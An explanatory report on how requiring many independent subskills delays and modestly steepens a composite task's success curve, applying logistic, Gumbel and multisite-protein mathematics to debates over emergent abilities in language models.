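# How the number of required subskills delays and steepens the success curve of a composite task

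## What the claim says and where it comes from

A composite task succeeds only if every one of its component abilities or steps, called subskills, succeeds. For example, one wrong digit spoils the sum when adding two long numbers by hand. Researchers who study how AI systems improve with more computation have used such tasks to explain why language models (programs trained to predict text) can fail at something almost completely through several rounds of scaling up before a larger model does it well. They propose that the subskills improve steadily the whole time, but success on a task that requires all of them at once barely rises until late.

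If a task requires ten independent steps to succeed, and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 11% of the time. At 95% per step, the task succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Raising each step's success rate by 19 percentage points, from 80% to 99%, raises the task's success rate by about 80 points.

### Success rates, odds and compute

A success rate $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed. If a task needs $k$ subskills, and their failures have nothing to do with each other, the success rate of the whole is the product of the parts:

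$$P = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_k$$

This is the product rule. When all $k$ subskills have the same success rate $s$, it simplifies to $P = s^k$, so ten steps at 80% give $0.8^{10} = 0.107$, the 11% above.

Raising a step's success rate from 80% to 95% to 99% is steady progress when measured in odds, the number of successes per failure. The odds are 4 at 80%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%, so each improvement multiplies them by about five. In percentage points the gains are 15 and then 4, but that scale works poorly near the top, where the remaining failures are what matter. The natural logarithm of the odds is the logit, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, where $s$ is the success rate. On the logit scale the three values are 1.39, 2.94 and 4.60, which are almost evenly spaced.

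Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. Developers increase it by multiplying, so researchers likewise plot results against its logarithm, log-compute. On that axis, $10^{22}$ operations is as far from $10^{23}$ as $10^{23}$ is from $10^{24}$.

The simplest version of the claim assumes that a subskill's logit rises linearly with log-compute. Its success rate then follows the logistic curve, $s = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the logit. This S-curve is nearly flat at the bottom and top and steepest at 50%. The rate α is the number of logits a subskill gains each time compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.72). At α = 1, the odds grow in proportion to compute. The table assumes α = 1 and multiplies compute by five from each row to the next (own arithmetic).

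| Relative compute | Odds of one subskill | Logit | Success of one subskill | Success of a task needing ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | −1.83 | 14% | below 0.000001% |
| 5 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 44% | 0.03% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.39 | 80% | 11% |
| 125 | 20 | 3.00 | 95% | 61% |
| 625 | 100 | 4.61 | 99% | 91% |
| 3,125 | 500 | 6.21 | 99.8% | 98% |

The first fivefold increase raises success on a subskill from 14% to 44% but barely improves success on the composite task. Composite success rises most, from 11% to 61%, where the subskill's curve has begun to flatten.

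### The multi-step explanation of sudden gains

The claim tries to explain a pattern seen in language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations.

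Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give figures for three-digit addition in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. They describe the first improvement as slight and the second as sudden. Training compute in such model families grows roughly in proportion to parameters, so compute about doubled between the first two models, while the odds of success rose 8.6-fold. Between the second and third, compute rose about 13-fold and the odds 46-fold. The "slight" improvement was therefore faster relative to compute, at 2.8 logits per unit of log-compute against 1.5 for the "sudden" one (own arithmetic). If the sum needs three equal subskills, one per digit, ignoring carries, the cube roots of the scores put success on each subskill at 22%,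 43% and 93%. The two rates then become 1.3 and 1.1, which is much closer to a straight line. Three models can't confirm the subskill explanation, but this result shows why it appealed to people.

The idea was already in the 2022 paper that introduced BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests for language models. Srivastava and colleagues noted that the tasks with sudden gains often involve several steps or components, or else brittle scoring. Berti and colleagues recount that the leaps disappeared when the BIG-bench researchers used measures that allow partial credit. Srivastava and colleagues also defined a measure of suddenness called breakthroughness. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates the formula. Leaving aside its sign, breakthroughness is the gap between the best and worst score in a series of models, divided by the square root of the median squared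 change from one model size to the next. Because the divisor uses a median, one large leap among many small changes barely affects it, and the result is high.

Wei and colleagues were cautious about this explanation. They wrote that scoring a long answer as right only if every character matches "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and that the same could hold for multi-step reasoning problems where only the final answer counts. They also checked six BIG-bench tasks with cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct text more probability. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were near chance, so the scores missed some of the improvement.

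Wei and colleagues nonetheless judged the explanation incomplete. It doesn't account for why the intermediate steps themselves rise above chance, and sudden gains also appear on classification tasks, where the model only picks an option and doesn't have to get every part of a long answer right. The second objection counts more against the scoring explanation than against the product rule, because picking one option may still require several subskills that no test measures. The first is harder to answer, since the product rule takes the subskills' curves as given. Wei and colleagues also mention that a problem with $l$ sequential steps might need a network at least on the order of $l$ layers deep, which would be a real threshold unrelated to multiplying success rates. They suggested building an artificial task out of known subtasks and tracking how each improves, much as Okawa, Lubana and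 colleagues (2023) later did with a toy image generator in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) provides a more direct check. It tested 19 models on a Korean reasoning benchmark and recorded their accuracy at each intermediate step. A straight-line fit to the smaller models predicted the top five models' accuracy at every step except the last, which in one part of the benchmark was a simple division. The paper attributes this to accumulated errors. That is plausible, but accumulated errors should bend the curves a little more at each step, so a break at the last step alone fits this explanation only loosely.

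As of 2026, researchers still disagree about whether emergent abilities are real. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues, who gave the multi-step effect a formula, attribute the jumps to the choice of metric, while several later studies find jumps even with smoother metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* argues for a third position, that near the critical scale, training runs differing only in random seed fall into two clusters, failures and successes, while the probability of success changes smoothly with scale.

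Much of that dispute is about whether the all-or-nothing score misleads. For a composite task it often doesn't, because people need the whole answer to be right. Wei replied to the critics, as Quanta Magazine reported, that only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic. In such cases, the product rule can describe a real late rise in something people care about, even if every subskill improved smoothly.

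### The last missing component

Other writers have applied similar reasoning to AI capability as a whole. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) collected arguments that progress might jump around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of human abilities. One argument, under the heading "Uneven skills", is that a machine needs some minimum level of every skill a task requires before it can replace a person, so by the time it reaches the last minimum, it may be far better than people at the other skills. For example, by the time a self-driving car can handle every road, it might already be much better than any human at noticing bicycles.

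AI Impacts considered the argument successfully countered, unless new evidence turned up. Its first reply was that if the argument worked, large jumps should be common whenever one kind of process replaces another, and they are rare. Its second was that people don't have to wait for the complete machine, because they can supply the missing part themselves, as drivers did when they began using computers to navigate. The group conceded that this doesn't work for every ability, since a human driver can't use a computer's reaction speed. The second reply matters a good deal for the product rule, because a person who fills in for the weakest subskill takes that factor out of the product.

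*Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, groups the variants under one name and distinguishes them from the idea of a "secret sauce". A secret sauce would be a great conceptual breakthrough near the end, while a missing gear can be a small part that the machine needs in order to run. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a current version. It suggests that human intelligence may have needed a mix of many factors, each of them "good enough", and that AI could make an important practical jump "once the last piece clicks into place". Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one possibility among several and add that their wider argument about the danger of AI doesn't depend on it.

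The case of the missing gear is easy to confuse with the case of ten improving steps, but the arithmetic is different. Suppose nine subskills already stand at 99% and the tenth lags far behind. The nine together succeed 91% of the time, so the whole task succeeds at 0.91 times the rate of the tenth (own arithmetic). Its curve is slightly lower than the tenth subskill's curve and no steeper. A jump in the task's success rate would require the tenth subskill itself to improve suddenly, for example because a laboratory discovers a new method.

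### Three statements that travel together

People who use the multi-step explanation tend to claim that success on the composite task starts rising later than success on its parts, that it rises faster once it starts, and that early progress on the task cannot be seen. Some of these claims can be true when others are false, and this report tests each one separately.

The composite task almost certainly lags behind its subskills, but the size of the lag is less certain. As long as the subskills succeed less than 100% of the time, $s^k$ is smaller than $s$, so the composite task reaches any given success rate later than its subskills do.

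It is less obvious that the composite's success rate also rises faster. It does in the table, where its largest gain in one row is 51 percentage points and the subskill's is 36. But in the missing gear example, the composite's success rate rises late and no more steeply than that of its last component.

The third statement is about the test as much as the task. When each of ten subskills succeeds 44% of the time, the whole task succeeds about three times in 10,000 attempts. A test of 200 questions would have a 94% chance of recording no successes, and it would almost surely have recorded none when the subskills were at 14% (own arithmetic). A test with several thousand questions, or one that scored the steps separately, would show some of the progress.

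Breakthroughness does not distinguish the three. Over the six rows of the table, it is 5.6 for a single subskill and higher, as it should be, for the composite, at 9.2. But adding three smaller models below the first row, each with a fifth of the compute of the next, raises the single subskill's score to 12.4 (own arithmetic). Its curve is exactly as steep as before, and the score rises only because the series contains more models that can't yet perform the subskill.

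### What the simplest version assumes

The formula $P = s^k$ holds only under four assumptions, and real tasks can violate any of them.

The claim assumes that all the subskills have the same success rate at any given level of compute. If their rates differ, multiplying them still gives the success rate of the composite task, but one weak subskill can account for most of the delay.

The rule requires the steps to succeed or fail independently at a given level of compute. Their success rates can all improve together as compute grows, but a given model's failures must not cluster on the same attempts. If ten steps with 80% success rates always failed together, the task would succeed 80% of the time, not the 11% given by the rule.

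There is only one attempt, with no chance to notice and repair a mistake. If each failed step could be retried once with the same chance of success, the success rate per step would rise from 80% to 96%, and the chance of completing ten such steps would be 66%.

The claim also assumes that nobody gets the right answer by luck. On a four-option question, a model whose reasoning fails still guesses correctly a quarter of the time, so a true success rate of 11% would produce a score of 33%.

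## Delay and steepness when all subskills are alike

If all four assumptions hold, putting the logistic curve into the product rule gives the composite's success rate when each subskill's logit is $x$:

$$P = s^k = \frac{1}{(1+e^{-x})^k}$$

Statisticians call this curve the type I generalized logistic distribution. It also appears in biochemistry, where Ryerson and Enciso, in *Ultrasensitivity in Independent Multisite Systems*, modelled a protein with several sites that an enzyme modifies independently. At enzyme concentration $E$, in suitable units, each site is modified with probability $E/(1+E)$, which is a logistic curve in the logarithm of $E$. They note that biochemists often treat such a protein as active only when every site is modified. The active share is then exactly $s^k$, with enzyme concentration in place of compute. Biochemists have long argued about how switch-like these proteins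 are, and much of that argument also applies to composite tasks.

### How far the midpoint moves

Setting $P$ to one half and solving for $x$ gives the delay in logits:

$$x_{50} = -\ln\left(2^{1/k} - 1\right)$$

With one subskill, the success curve has its midpoint at zero. The midpoint moves to 0.88 with two subskills, 2.63 with ten and 4.97 with a hundred. For the composite task to succeed 50% of the time, each subskill must succeed 71% of the time if there are two, 93.3% if there are ten and 99.3% if there are a hundred (own arithmetic).

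For large $k$, $2^{1/k} - 1$ is very nearly $\ln 2 / k$, so the delay is about $\ln k + 0.37$. This approximation is already good at ten subskills, where it gives 2.67 and the exact delay is 2.63.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the number of subskills, $k$, because small failure rates add up. When subskills are reliable, a task that needs $k$ of them fails about $k$ times as often as any one of them. If the number of subskills doubles, each must fail half as often to keep the composite success rate the same. Near the top of a logistic curve, the failure rate falls in proportion to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute, so halving it always takes another 0.69 logits. Going from 1,000 subskills to 2,000 therefore adds as much delay as going from 10 to 20, and the delay grows slowly but without limit.

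Dividing a difference in logits by the rate α and taking the exponential gives the corresponding ratio of compute. The composite therefore needs about $(1.44k)^{1/\alpha}$ times as much compute as one subskill to reach 50%. In the previous section's table, where α is 1, a single subskill reaches 50% at about 6 units of compute and the ten-subskill task at about 87, which is 14 times as much. The number of subskills alone doesn't determine this factor, because it also depends heavily on α. For ten subskills, it would be 3.7 at α = 2 and 194 at α = 0.5 (own arithmetic).

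Okawa and colleagues found the same logarithm in a toy model of training time. They assume that at every training step a model has the same chance $p$ of learning each ability it still lacks, and that it never forgets one. The probability that it has all $n$ abilities after $t$ steps is $(1-(1-p)^t)^n$. With $p$ at 1%, a model has an even chance of having one ability after about 69 steps, all of ten after about 269 and all of a hundred after about 495 (own calculation from their formula). Their horizontal axis is training time rather than its logarithm, so each tenfold increase in the number of abilities adds a roughly fixed number of steps, whereas in the logistic case it multiplies the compute.

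### The ceiling on steepness

In success probability per logit, the composite's slope is

$$\frac{dP}{dx} = k\,s^k(1-s)$$

This is greatest when $s = k/(k+1)$, which means odds of $k$ to 1 and a logit of exactly $\ln k$. Substituting that value gives the maximum slope:

$$\left(\frac{k}{k+1}\right)^{k+1}$$

The maximum slope is 1/4 with one subskill and rises with $k$ toward $1/e$, or 0.368. The table lists it with the delay and two measures of how much improvement the rise in composite success takes (own arithmetic). These three distances are in logits, and dividing them by α converts them to units of $\ln C$.

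| Subskills $k$ | Delay | Maximum slope per logit | 10–90 width | Distance from 0.1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 4.39 | 6.91 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.296 | 3.69 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 1.91 | 0.335 | 3.31 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.63 | 0.350 | 3.20 | 2.63 |
| 100 | 4.97 | 0.366 | 3.10 | 2.33 |
| Limit | none | 0.368 | 3.08 | 2.30 |

As a task requires more subskills, the delay grows without limit, but the steepness levels off. The maximum slope of the task's success curve never exceeds $4/e$, or about 1.47, times that of a single subskill's curve. Going from one subskill to ten produces 85% of the possible increase in maximum slope.

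In the earlier table, the task's largest gain from one row to the next was 1.42 times the subskill's, which is already close to this ceiling. The task's rise looks dramatic there mostly because it starts near zero.

Raising the number of subskills $k$ from 10 to 100 barely changes the composite's slope at its midpoint, from 0.335 to 0.345 (own arithmetic). More subskills improve at once, but the composite rarely succeeds until each one is close to perfect, and by then each is improving slowly. At the midpoint of a ten-subskill task, every subskill is at 93.3% and gains 6.2 percentage points per logit, a quarter of its top speed. At the midpoint of a hundred-subskill task, every subskill is at 99.3% and gains 0.69 points per logit. Ten times as many subskills are improving, each about a ninth as fast, so the two effects nearly cancel.

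This could still be a quirk of identical subskills. Perhaps some clever arrangement, with a few subskills maturing early and others late, would produce a sharper jump. It can't, as long as the subskills share the rate α. The proof is short (own arithmetic). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and $\ln s_i$ rises by $\alpha(1-s_i)$ per unit of $\ln C$. So the composite's slope against log-compute is

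$$\frac{dP}{d\ln C} = \alpha P \sum_i (1-s_i)$$

For any success rate, $1-s$ is at most $\ln(1/s)$. At 80%, for example, the two are 0.200 and 0.223. Adding up $\ln(1/s_i)$ over all the subskills gives $\ln(1/P)$, because $P$ is their product. Therefore

$$\frac{dP}{d\ln C} \le \alpha P \ln\frac{1}{P} \le \frac{\alpha}{e}$$

The last step holds because $P\ln(1/P)$ is largest at $P = 1/e$, where it equals $1/e$. A single subskill has a maximum slope of $\alpha/4$, and $\alpha/e$ is $4/e$ times that. The argument does not depend on the subskills' midpoints, so these can differ. If the rates also differ, the fastest rate replaces $\alpha$.

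The middle expression limits the slope at every success rate, so $-\ln\ln(1/P)$ can rise by at most α per unit of $\ln C$. Going from 10% to 90% raises that quantity by 3.08, and going from 0.1% to 50% raises it by 2.30. The two widths in the table's last row, $3.08/\alpha$ and $2.30/\alpha$, are therefore lower bounds for every composite task built from logistic subskills with a common rate, regardless of the number or arrangement of subskills.

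The ceiling comes from needing every subskill, not just from having many of them. Ryerson and Enciso also consider proteins that become active once some threshold number of sites carries the modification. A similar task that needed any 50 of 100 subskills would go from a 10% to a 90% success rate within about half a logit, around the subskills' own midpoint (own arithmetic). Successes and failures average out in such a task, and they do so more exactly as the number of subskills grows. Averaging doesn't help a task that needs all 100, because a single failure makes the whole task fail.

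### The bottom moves further than the top

Adding subskills delays the composite's success curve. It also steepens the curve a little, because the bottom moves further than the top. The table gives the logit at which the success rate passes each of three levels (own arithmetic).

| Success rate | One subskill | Ten subskills | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | 0.54 | 5.13 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
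| 99% | 4.60 | 6.90 | 2.31 |

At the top of the curve, the reason is again that failures add up, which also caused the delay. For a task with ten subskills to fail only 1% of the time, each subskill has to fail only about 0.1% of the time. That is a tenfold reduction, and the natural logarithm of ten is 2.30.

At the bottom of the curve, the subskills' small success rates multiply to a much smaller one. Ten subskills that each succeed 1% of the time would complete the task once in $10^{20}$ attempts. The task doesn't reach 1% success until each subskill reaches 63%, past the midpoint of its own curve. By the time anyone sees the task succeed, the subskills are already past the slow early part of their curves.

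Far below the midpoint, composite success grows in proportion to $e^{kx}$, so the lower tail becomes $k$ times steeper. Far above it, the failure rate is $k e^{-x}$, which falls at the same rate whatever $k$ is. If the curve is treated as a probability distribution, its variance is the sum of a lower-tail part and an upper-tail part. Each part is 1.64 for one subskill, but with ten subskills the lower part shrinks to 0.11 while the upper part is unchanged (own arithmetic). Adding more subskills can therefore steepen the curve only slightly, since it can remove at most the remaining 0.11 of the lower part.

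The composite's success curve is lopsided, rising faster in its lower half than in its upper half. A single subskill takes 4.60 logits to go from 1% to 50% and another 4.60 to go from 50% to 99%, while a composite of ten subskills takes 2.10 and then 4.27. Anyone who watches only the composite gets less warning between its first successes and the point where it mostly works, because going from 1% to 90% takes 4.01 logits instead of 6.79 for a single subskill. Going from 90% to 99% takes nearly the same for both, 2.35 logits for the composite and 2.40 for a single subskill, so a developer who needs very high reliability waits about as long for that last stretch either way.

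### The shape the curve settles into

As the number of subskills grows, the curve approaches a fixed shape. To see it, measure the logit from the steepest point by writing $x = \ln k + y$. The formula for $P$ becomes

$$P = \left(1 + \frac{e^{-y}}{k}\right)^{-k} \longrightarrow \exp\left(-e^{-y}\right)$$

The limit on the right is the Gumbel curve. *A comparative review of generalizations of the Gumbel extreme value distribution* (2015) lists the corresponding limit for the type IV generalized logistic distribution, a wider family that includes type I. The type IV distribution becomes a Gumbel distribution when one of its shape parameters is 1 and the other grows without limit.

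The Gumbel curve comes from extreme-value theory, the study of the largest of many random quantities, which also applies to composite tasks. Suppose each attempt at a task has $k$ hurdles with random, independent heights, and a model at level $x$ completes the task if it clears the highest one. If $F(x)$ is the chance that a single hurdle is no higher than $x$, the chance that the highest of $k$ is no higher than $x$ is $F(x)^k$, as *Noise-induced phase slips, log-periodic oscillations, and the Gumbel distribution* (2014) sets out. If the heights follow a logistic distribution, this is the product rule. Adding hurdles tends to raise the highest one, so the delay grows, but its height doesn't become much more predictable. The standard deviation is 1.81 logits for one hurdle and 1.32 for the highest of ten, and it never drops below 1.28 (own arithmetic).

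Once the curve has its Gumbel shape, adding subskills only shifts it. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) states that the maximum of $n$ independent Gumbel variables with the same location and scale $\beta$ is also Gumbel, with the same scale and a location higher by $\beta \ln n$. In logits, $\beta$ is 1. A task with 1,000 subskills is equivalent to ten tasks of 100 subskills that must all succeed. The curves for those ten tasks already have nearly the Gumbel shape, so combining the tasks delays success by another $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ logits and leaves the curve about as steep as before.

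*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) assumes that each step already has this shape. A step's success rate is $\exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$, where $N$ is the size of the model, which is a Gumbel curve in $\ln N$. If all the steps share one α, multiplying their success rates adds up the constants $c$, which delays the composite's curve without steepening it. If the values of α differ, the paper proves that composite success improves more slowly than a single law of this form would predict. The modest steepening in the table therefore depends on the logistic shape of a subskill's curve and does not occur with this other plausible shape.

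The Gumbel curve is more accurate near the top of the rise than near the bottom. With ten subskills, the exact formula matches it at 90% but gives 0.5% where the Gumbel curve gives 0.1% (own arithmetic). For a task with only a few subskills, a forecast based on the Gumbel limit would put the first successes too late.

### Three meanings of "steeper"

Steepness can refer to any of three measurements of a composite task's success curve, and these give very different answers when the task requires ten subskills.

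One measure of steepness is the slope in probability, which is how many percentage points the task gains per unit of log-compute. Requiring ten subskills makes the maximum slope 40% higher than for a single subskill, and no number of subskills can raise it by more than 47%. Once a task that needs many skills starts to improve, it therefore improves a little faster than the skills themselves.

Another measure of steepness is the 10–90 width, the range of log-compute over which success on the composite task rises from 10% to 90%. Requiring ten subskills instead of one narrows this range by 27%, and the reduction approaches 30% as the number of subskills grows.

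The last is the slope of $\ln P$ against log-compute, which measures proportional growth. It equals $\alpha k(1-s)$, so when the subskills rarely succeed it is close to $k$ times a single subskill's slope, and it grows without limit as $k$ increases. In the earlier table, one fivefold increase in compute multiplied the subskill's success rate by 3.2 and the task's by about 120,000. Over that stretch, the task's curve is ten times as steep by this measure, but its success rate rises only from almost zero to 0.03%.

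Proportional growth is also more modest at success rates high enough for a test to measure. By the inequality used in the proof, the slope of $\ln P$ is at most $\alpha\ln(1/P)$. At 1% success, a ten-subskill task grows 3.7 times as fast, proportionally, as a single subskill at 1%. At 0.1% success, the ratio is 5.0. The ratio reaches nine only when each subskill is at 10%, where the task succeeds once in ten billion attempts (own arithmetic).

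Biochemists have had this confusion about multisite proteins. They usually measure switching by the Hill coefficient, which is 1 for a single site and higher for a sharper response. Gunawardena (2005), in *Multisite protein phosphorylation makes a good threshold*, recounts the standard reasoning that if full modification takes two separate collisions with an enzyme, the response grows with the square of the dose, so the Hill coefficient is two. By the same logic, other biochemists assigned a coefficient of six to a protein that needs six modifications. For six independent sites, the formula $s^k$ gives a coefficient of 1.34 under Ryerson and Enciso's definition, which uses the 10–90 width (own arithmetic). The response grows with the sixth power of the dose only at doses where almost none of the protein is active.

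Gunawardena analysed proteins whose sites gain and lose phosphate groups in a fixed order. With many sites, the fully modified share stays near zero up to a threshold dose and then climbs gradually, so the protein is a good threshold but a poor switch. He expected proteins whose sites are modified in no fixed order to switch no better, though he said his argument wasn't rigorous. The exact formula for independent sites supports this. By his calculation, ten ordered sites need a 9.8-fold increase in dose to raise the fully modified share from 10% to 90%, while ten independent sites need a 24-fold increase (own arithmetic).

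He also showed that two reasonable measures of sharpness can rank the same pair of curves in opposite orders. He compared his ten-site curve with a textbook switch whose Hill coefficient is 4. The switch goes from 10% to 90% over a threefold increase in dose, which makes it sharper by width, but the ten-site curve has the greater proportional growth at every dose, which is the slope of $\ln P$. Two people who disagree about whether a language model's arithmetic improved sharply can likewise both be right if one means width and the other means the slope of $\ln P$.

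Dougoud, Mazza and Vinckenbosch (2015), in *Ultrasensitivity and sharp threshold theorems for multisite systems*, warn that the 10–90 range alone can miss a sharp switch, and they recommend computing the effective Hill coefficient over many ranges. For a product of ten logistic curves, the choice of range makes little difference. The coefficient is 1.37 over the 10–90 range, 1.44 from 1% to 99% and 1.50 from 0.1% to 99.9% (own arithmetic). However, Dougoud and colleagues show that the effective coefficient is the mean of the local slope in logits over the range, and for ten subskills that slope falls from 10 at the very bottom to 1 at the very top. A range that covers both ends evenly therefore hides how lopsided the curve is. The distance from 0.1% to 50% shows this much better, since ten subskills cut it from 6.91 logits to 2.63.

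Okawa and colleagues describe learning in their toy model as much sharper when a task combines more abilities, which is true in proportional terms but not in absolute terms. Early in training, the probability of having all $n$ abilities grows with the $n$th power of time. But the largest gain in probability per training step falls as abilities are added, from $p$ for a single ability to 0.39$p$ for ten, and the time needed to go from 10% to 90% gets longer (own arithmetic, for small $p$). The curves on their plot look sharp because a long flat stretch comes before a rise of ordinary speed.

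### A worked case in compute

Suppose one subskill's success rate rises from 10% to 90% as compute increases a hundredfold, so its rate α is 0.954. The table shows the compute at which a task reaches each success rate if it needs one, ten or a hundred such subskills (own arithmetic). The unit is the compute at which a single subskill reaches 10%.

| Success rate | One subskill | Ten subskills | A hundred subskills |
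|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 18 | 250 |
| 10% | 1 | 41 | 510 |
| 50% | 10 | 158 | 1,820 |
| 90% | 100 | 1,170 | 13,200 |
| 99% | 1,230 | 13,800 | 155,000 |

The ten-subskill task needs about 16 times as much compute as one subskill to reach 50%, and the hundred-subskill task needs about 180 times as much. The 10–90 width is 2 orders of magnitude for one subskill, 1.45 for ten, and 1.41 for a hundred. Going from ten subskills to a hundred therefore raises the compute needed to reach 50% by more than a factor of ten but narrows the transition by only about 3%.

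Adding subskills reduces the warning time more than it reduces the width. Going from 1% to 90% success takes a 1,230-fold increase in compute with one subskill and a 67-fold increase with ten. If a developer used four times as much compute for each new model, the rise would take about five models with one subskill and three with ten.

These transitions are narrower on a logarithmic scale, but they take more compute in absolute terms. Going from 10% to 90% success takes 99 more units of compute for a task with one subskill, about 1,130 for a task with ten and about 12,700 for a task with a hundred.

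The same jump in success between two models also takes less improvement per step when a task has many steps. A rise from 1% to 60% requires a 149-fold gain in the odds of success if the task is a single skill. If the task has a great many steps, the rise only requires each step to fail one ninth as often. With ten steps, each step's success rate goes from 63% to 95%. At the rate in this example, the jump would take about 190 times more compute for the single skill, about 12 times more for the ten-step task, and about 10 times more for the task with very many steps (own arithmetic).

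## Why the single-skill curve decides whether steepness keeps growing

The $4/e$ limit on extra steepness comes from the logistic curve, where the probability of failure shrinks at a constant proportional rate as it nears zero. If a subskill's proportional rate keeps increasing instead, the composite's curve keeps steepening as the number of subskills grows. If the rate keeps decreasing, extra subskills make the curve shallower.

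### The r/e rule

Let $q = 1 - s$ be the failure rate of one subskill, and let $x$ be log-compute, $\ln C$. A task with many identical subskills rarely succeeds until $q$ is small, and then

$$P = (1-q)^k \approx e^{-kq}$$

The quantity $kq$ is the average number of subskills that fail in one attempt. Let $r$ be the proportional rate at which failures disappear:

$$r = -\frac{d\ln q}{dx}$$

If $r$ is 2, for example, a 1% increase in compute removes about 2% of the remaining failures. Differentiating $P$ gives

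$$\frac{dP}{dx} \approx r \times kq\,e^{-kq}$$

The factor after the multiplication sign is largest when $kq = 1$, where it equals $1/e$. So if $r$ changes slowly, the composite's maximum slope is about $r/e$, with $r$ measured where each subskill fails once in $k$ attempts (own arithmetic). At that point, attempts at the composite task contain one subskill failure on average, and 37% contain none.

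The number of subskills therefore determines which part of the single-skill curve matters. For ten subskills it is the part around 10% failure, for a hundred around 1%, and for a thousand around 0.1%. A thousand-subskill task rises more steeply than a hundred-subskill task only if $r$ is larger at 0.1% failure than at 1%. Most measurements are in the middle of the curve, which doesn't affect this comparison.

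The same $r$ also controls the delay. The composite reaches 50% when $kq$ is about 0.69, so if $k$ grows by a factor of $e$, $q$ has to shrink by the same factor, which takes about $1/r$ units of log-compute. A larger $r$ makes the composite curve steeper but shortens the added delay, so extra subskills can't add a lot of both steepness and delay.

### Three single-skill curves compared

On the logistic curve, $r$ equals $\alpha s$, so it has already reached $0.9\alpha$ when the subskill fails 10% of the time, and it can never exceed $\alpha$. Near the top of the curve, the failure rate follows a power law, falling in proportion to $C^{-\alpha}$.

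The normal cumulative curve is the running total of a bell curve. A subskill would follow it if models answered each question correctly above some compute threshold, and those thresholds followed a bell curve in log-compute. It looks much like the logistic curve, but its $r$ keeps growing, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ at a failure rate of $1/k$.

A failure rate can also fall exponentially in compute, as $q = e^{-C/c}$ for some constant $c$. Each additional unit of compute then removes the same share of the remaining failures. Equal steps on a logarithmic axis add more units as compute grows, so each step removes a larger share of the remaining failures than the last. At a failure rate of $1/k$, $r$ is $\ln k$.

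The table gives $r$ for each curve and the 10–90 width of the composite as a share of the width for one subskill (calculated for this report). Depending on the row, $r$ is measured per logit, per standard deviation or per unit of $\ln C$.

| Curve of one subskill | $r$ at 10% failure | $r$ at 1% failure | Width, $k=1$ | $k=10$ | $k=100$ | $k=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.90 | 0.99 | 100% | 73% | 70% | 70% |
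| Normal cumulative | 1.75 | 2.67 | 100% | 58% | 42% | 34% |
| Failure exponential in compute | 2.30 | 4.61 | 100% | 34% | 19% | 13% |

Unlike the logistic composite, the exponential and normal composites keep narrowing without limit, though slowly. Once there are many subskills, halving the width requires roughly squaring their number for the exponential composite and raising it to roughly the fourth power for the normal one.

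The rule is accurate enough to use. With 100 subskills, it gives maximum slopes of 0.364, 0.980 and 1.69 for the three rows, compared with exact values of 0.366, 0.993 and 1.74. With ten subskills, its estimates are 5% to 13% too low because $r$ changes noticeably over the range that matters (own arithmetic).

The differences are large when measured in compute. The next table assumes, like the worked case in the previous section, that one subskill goes from 10% to 90% over a hundredfold increase in compute. For the exponential row, this requires replacing $C/c$ with $(C/c)^{0.67}$, which stretches the curve without changing the percentages above. All figures are multiples of compute (own arithmetic).

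| Curve of one subskill | Delay, ten subskills | Delay, a hundred | From 10% to 90%, ten subskills | From 10% to 90%, a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 16 | 180 | 28 | 26 |
| Normal cumulative | 15 | 83 | 14 | 7 |
| Failure exponential in compute | 7.6 | 19 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

If each new model used four times as much compute as the last, the success rate on a hundred-subskill task would take two or three models to rise from 10% to 90% in the logistic case. In the exponential case, it could rise that much from one model to the next.

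Ordinary test scores can hardly distinguish the first two curves. If $x$ is measured in standard deviations, a logistic curve with logit $1.702x$ stays within one percentage point of the normal curve everywhere. When a task with a hundred subskills that follow the normal curve succeeds 50% of the time, each subskill succeeds 99.3% of the time. At the same $x$, the logistic curve gives 98.5%, and a task with a hundred such subskills would succeed only 22% of the time (own arithmetic). A 200-question test can't reliably detect the difference between 99.3% and 98.5%, because its standard error at that level is almost a percentage point. Anyone who fits a logistic curve to a subskill's mid-range scores and raises it to the hundredth power is therefore relying on a tail that nobody has measured. Determining which curve language models follow requires data on subskills with success rates near 100%.

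### The highest of many hurdles

In the extreme-value picture, a model completes a task by clearing the highest of $k$ random hurdles. The failure rate $q$ is the share of hurdles taller than the model's level, and $r$ is how quickly hurdles become rarer with height. Only the tail of the height distribution matters, because the highest hurdle is usually in the tail. With a hundred hurdles, for example, it is usually near the height that only one hurdle in a hundred exceeds.

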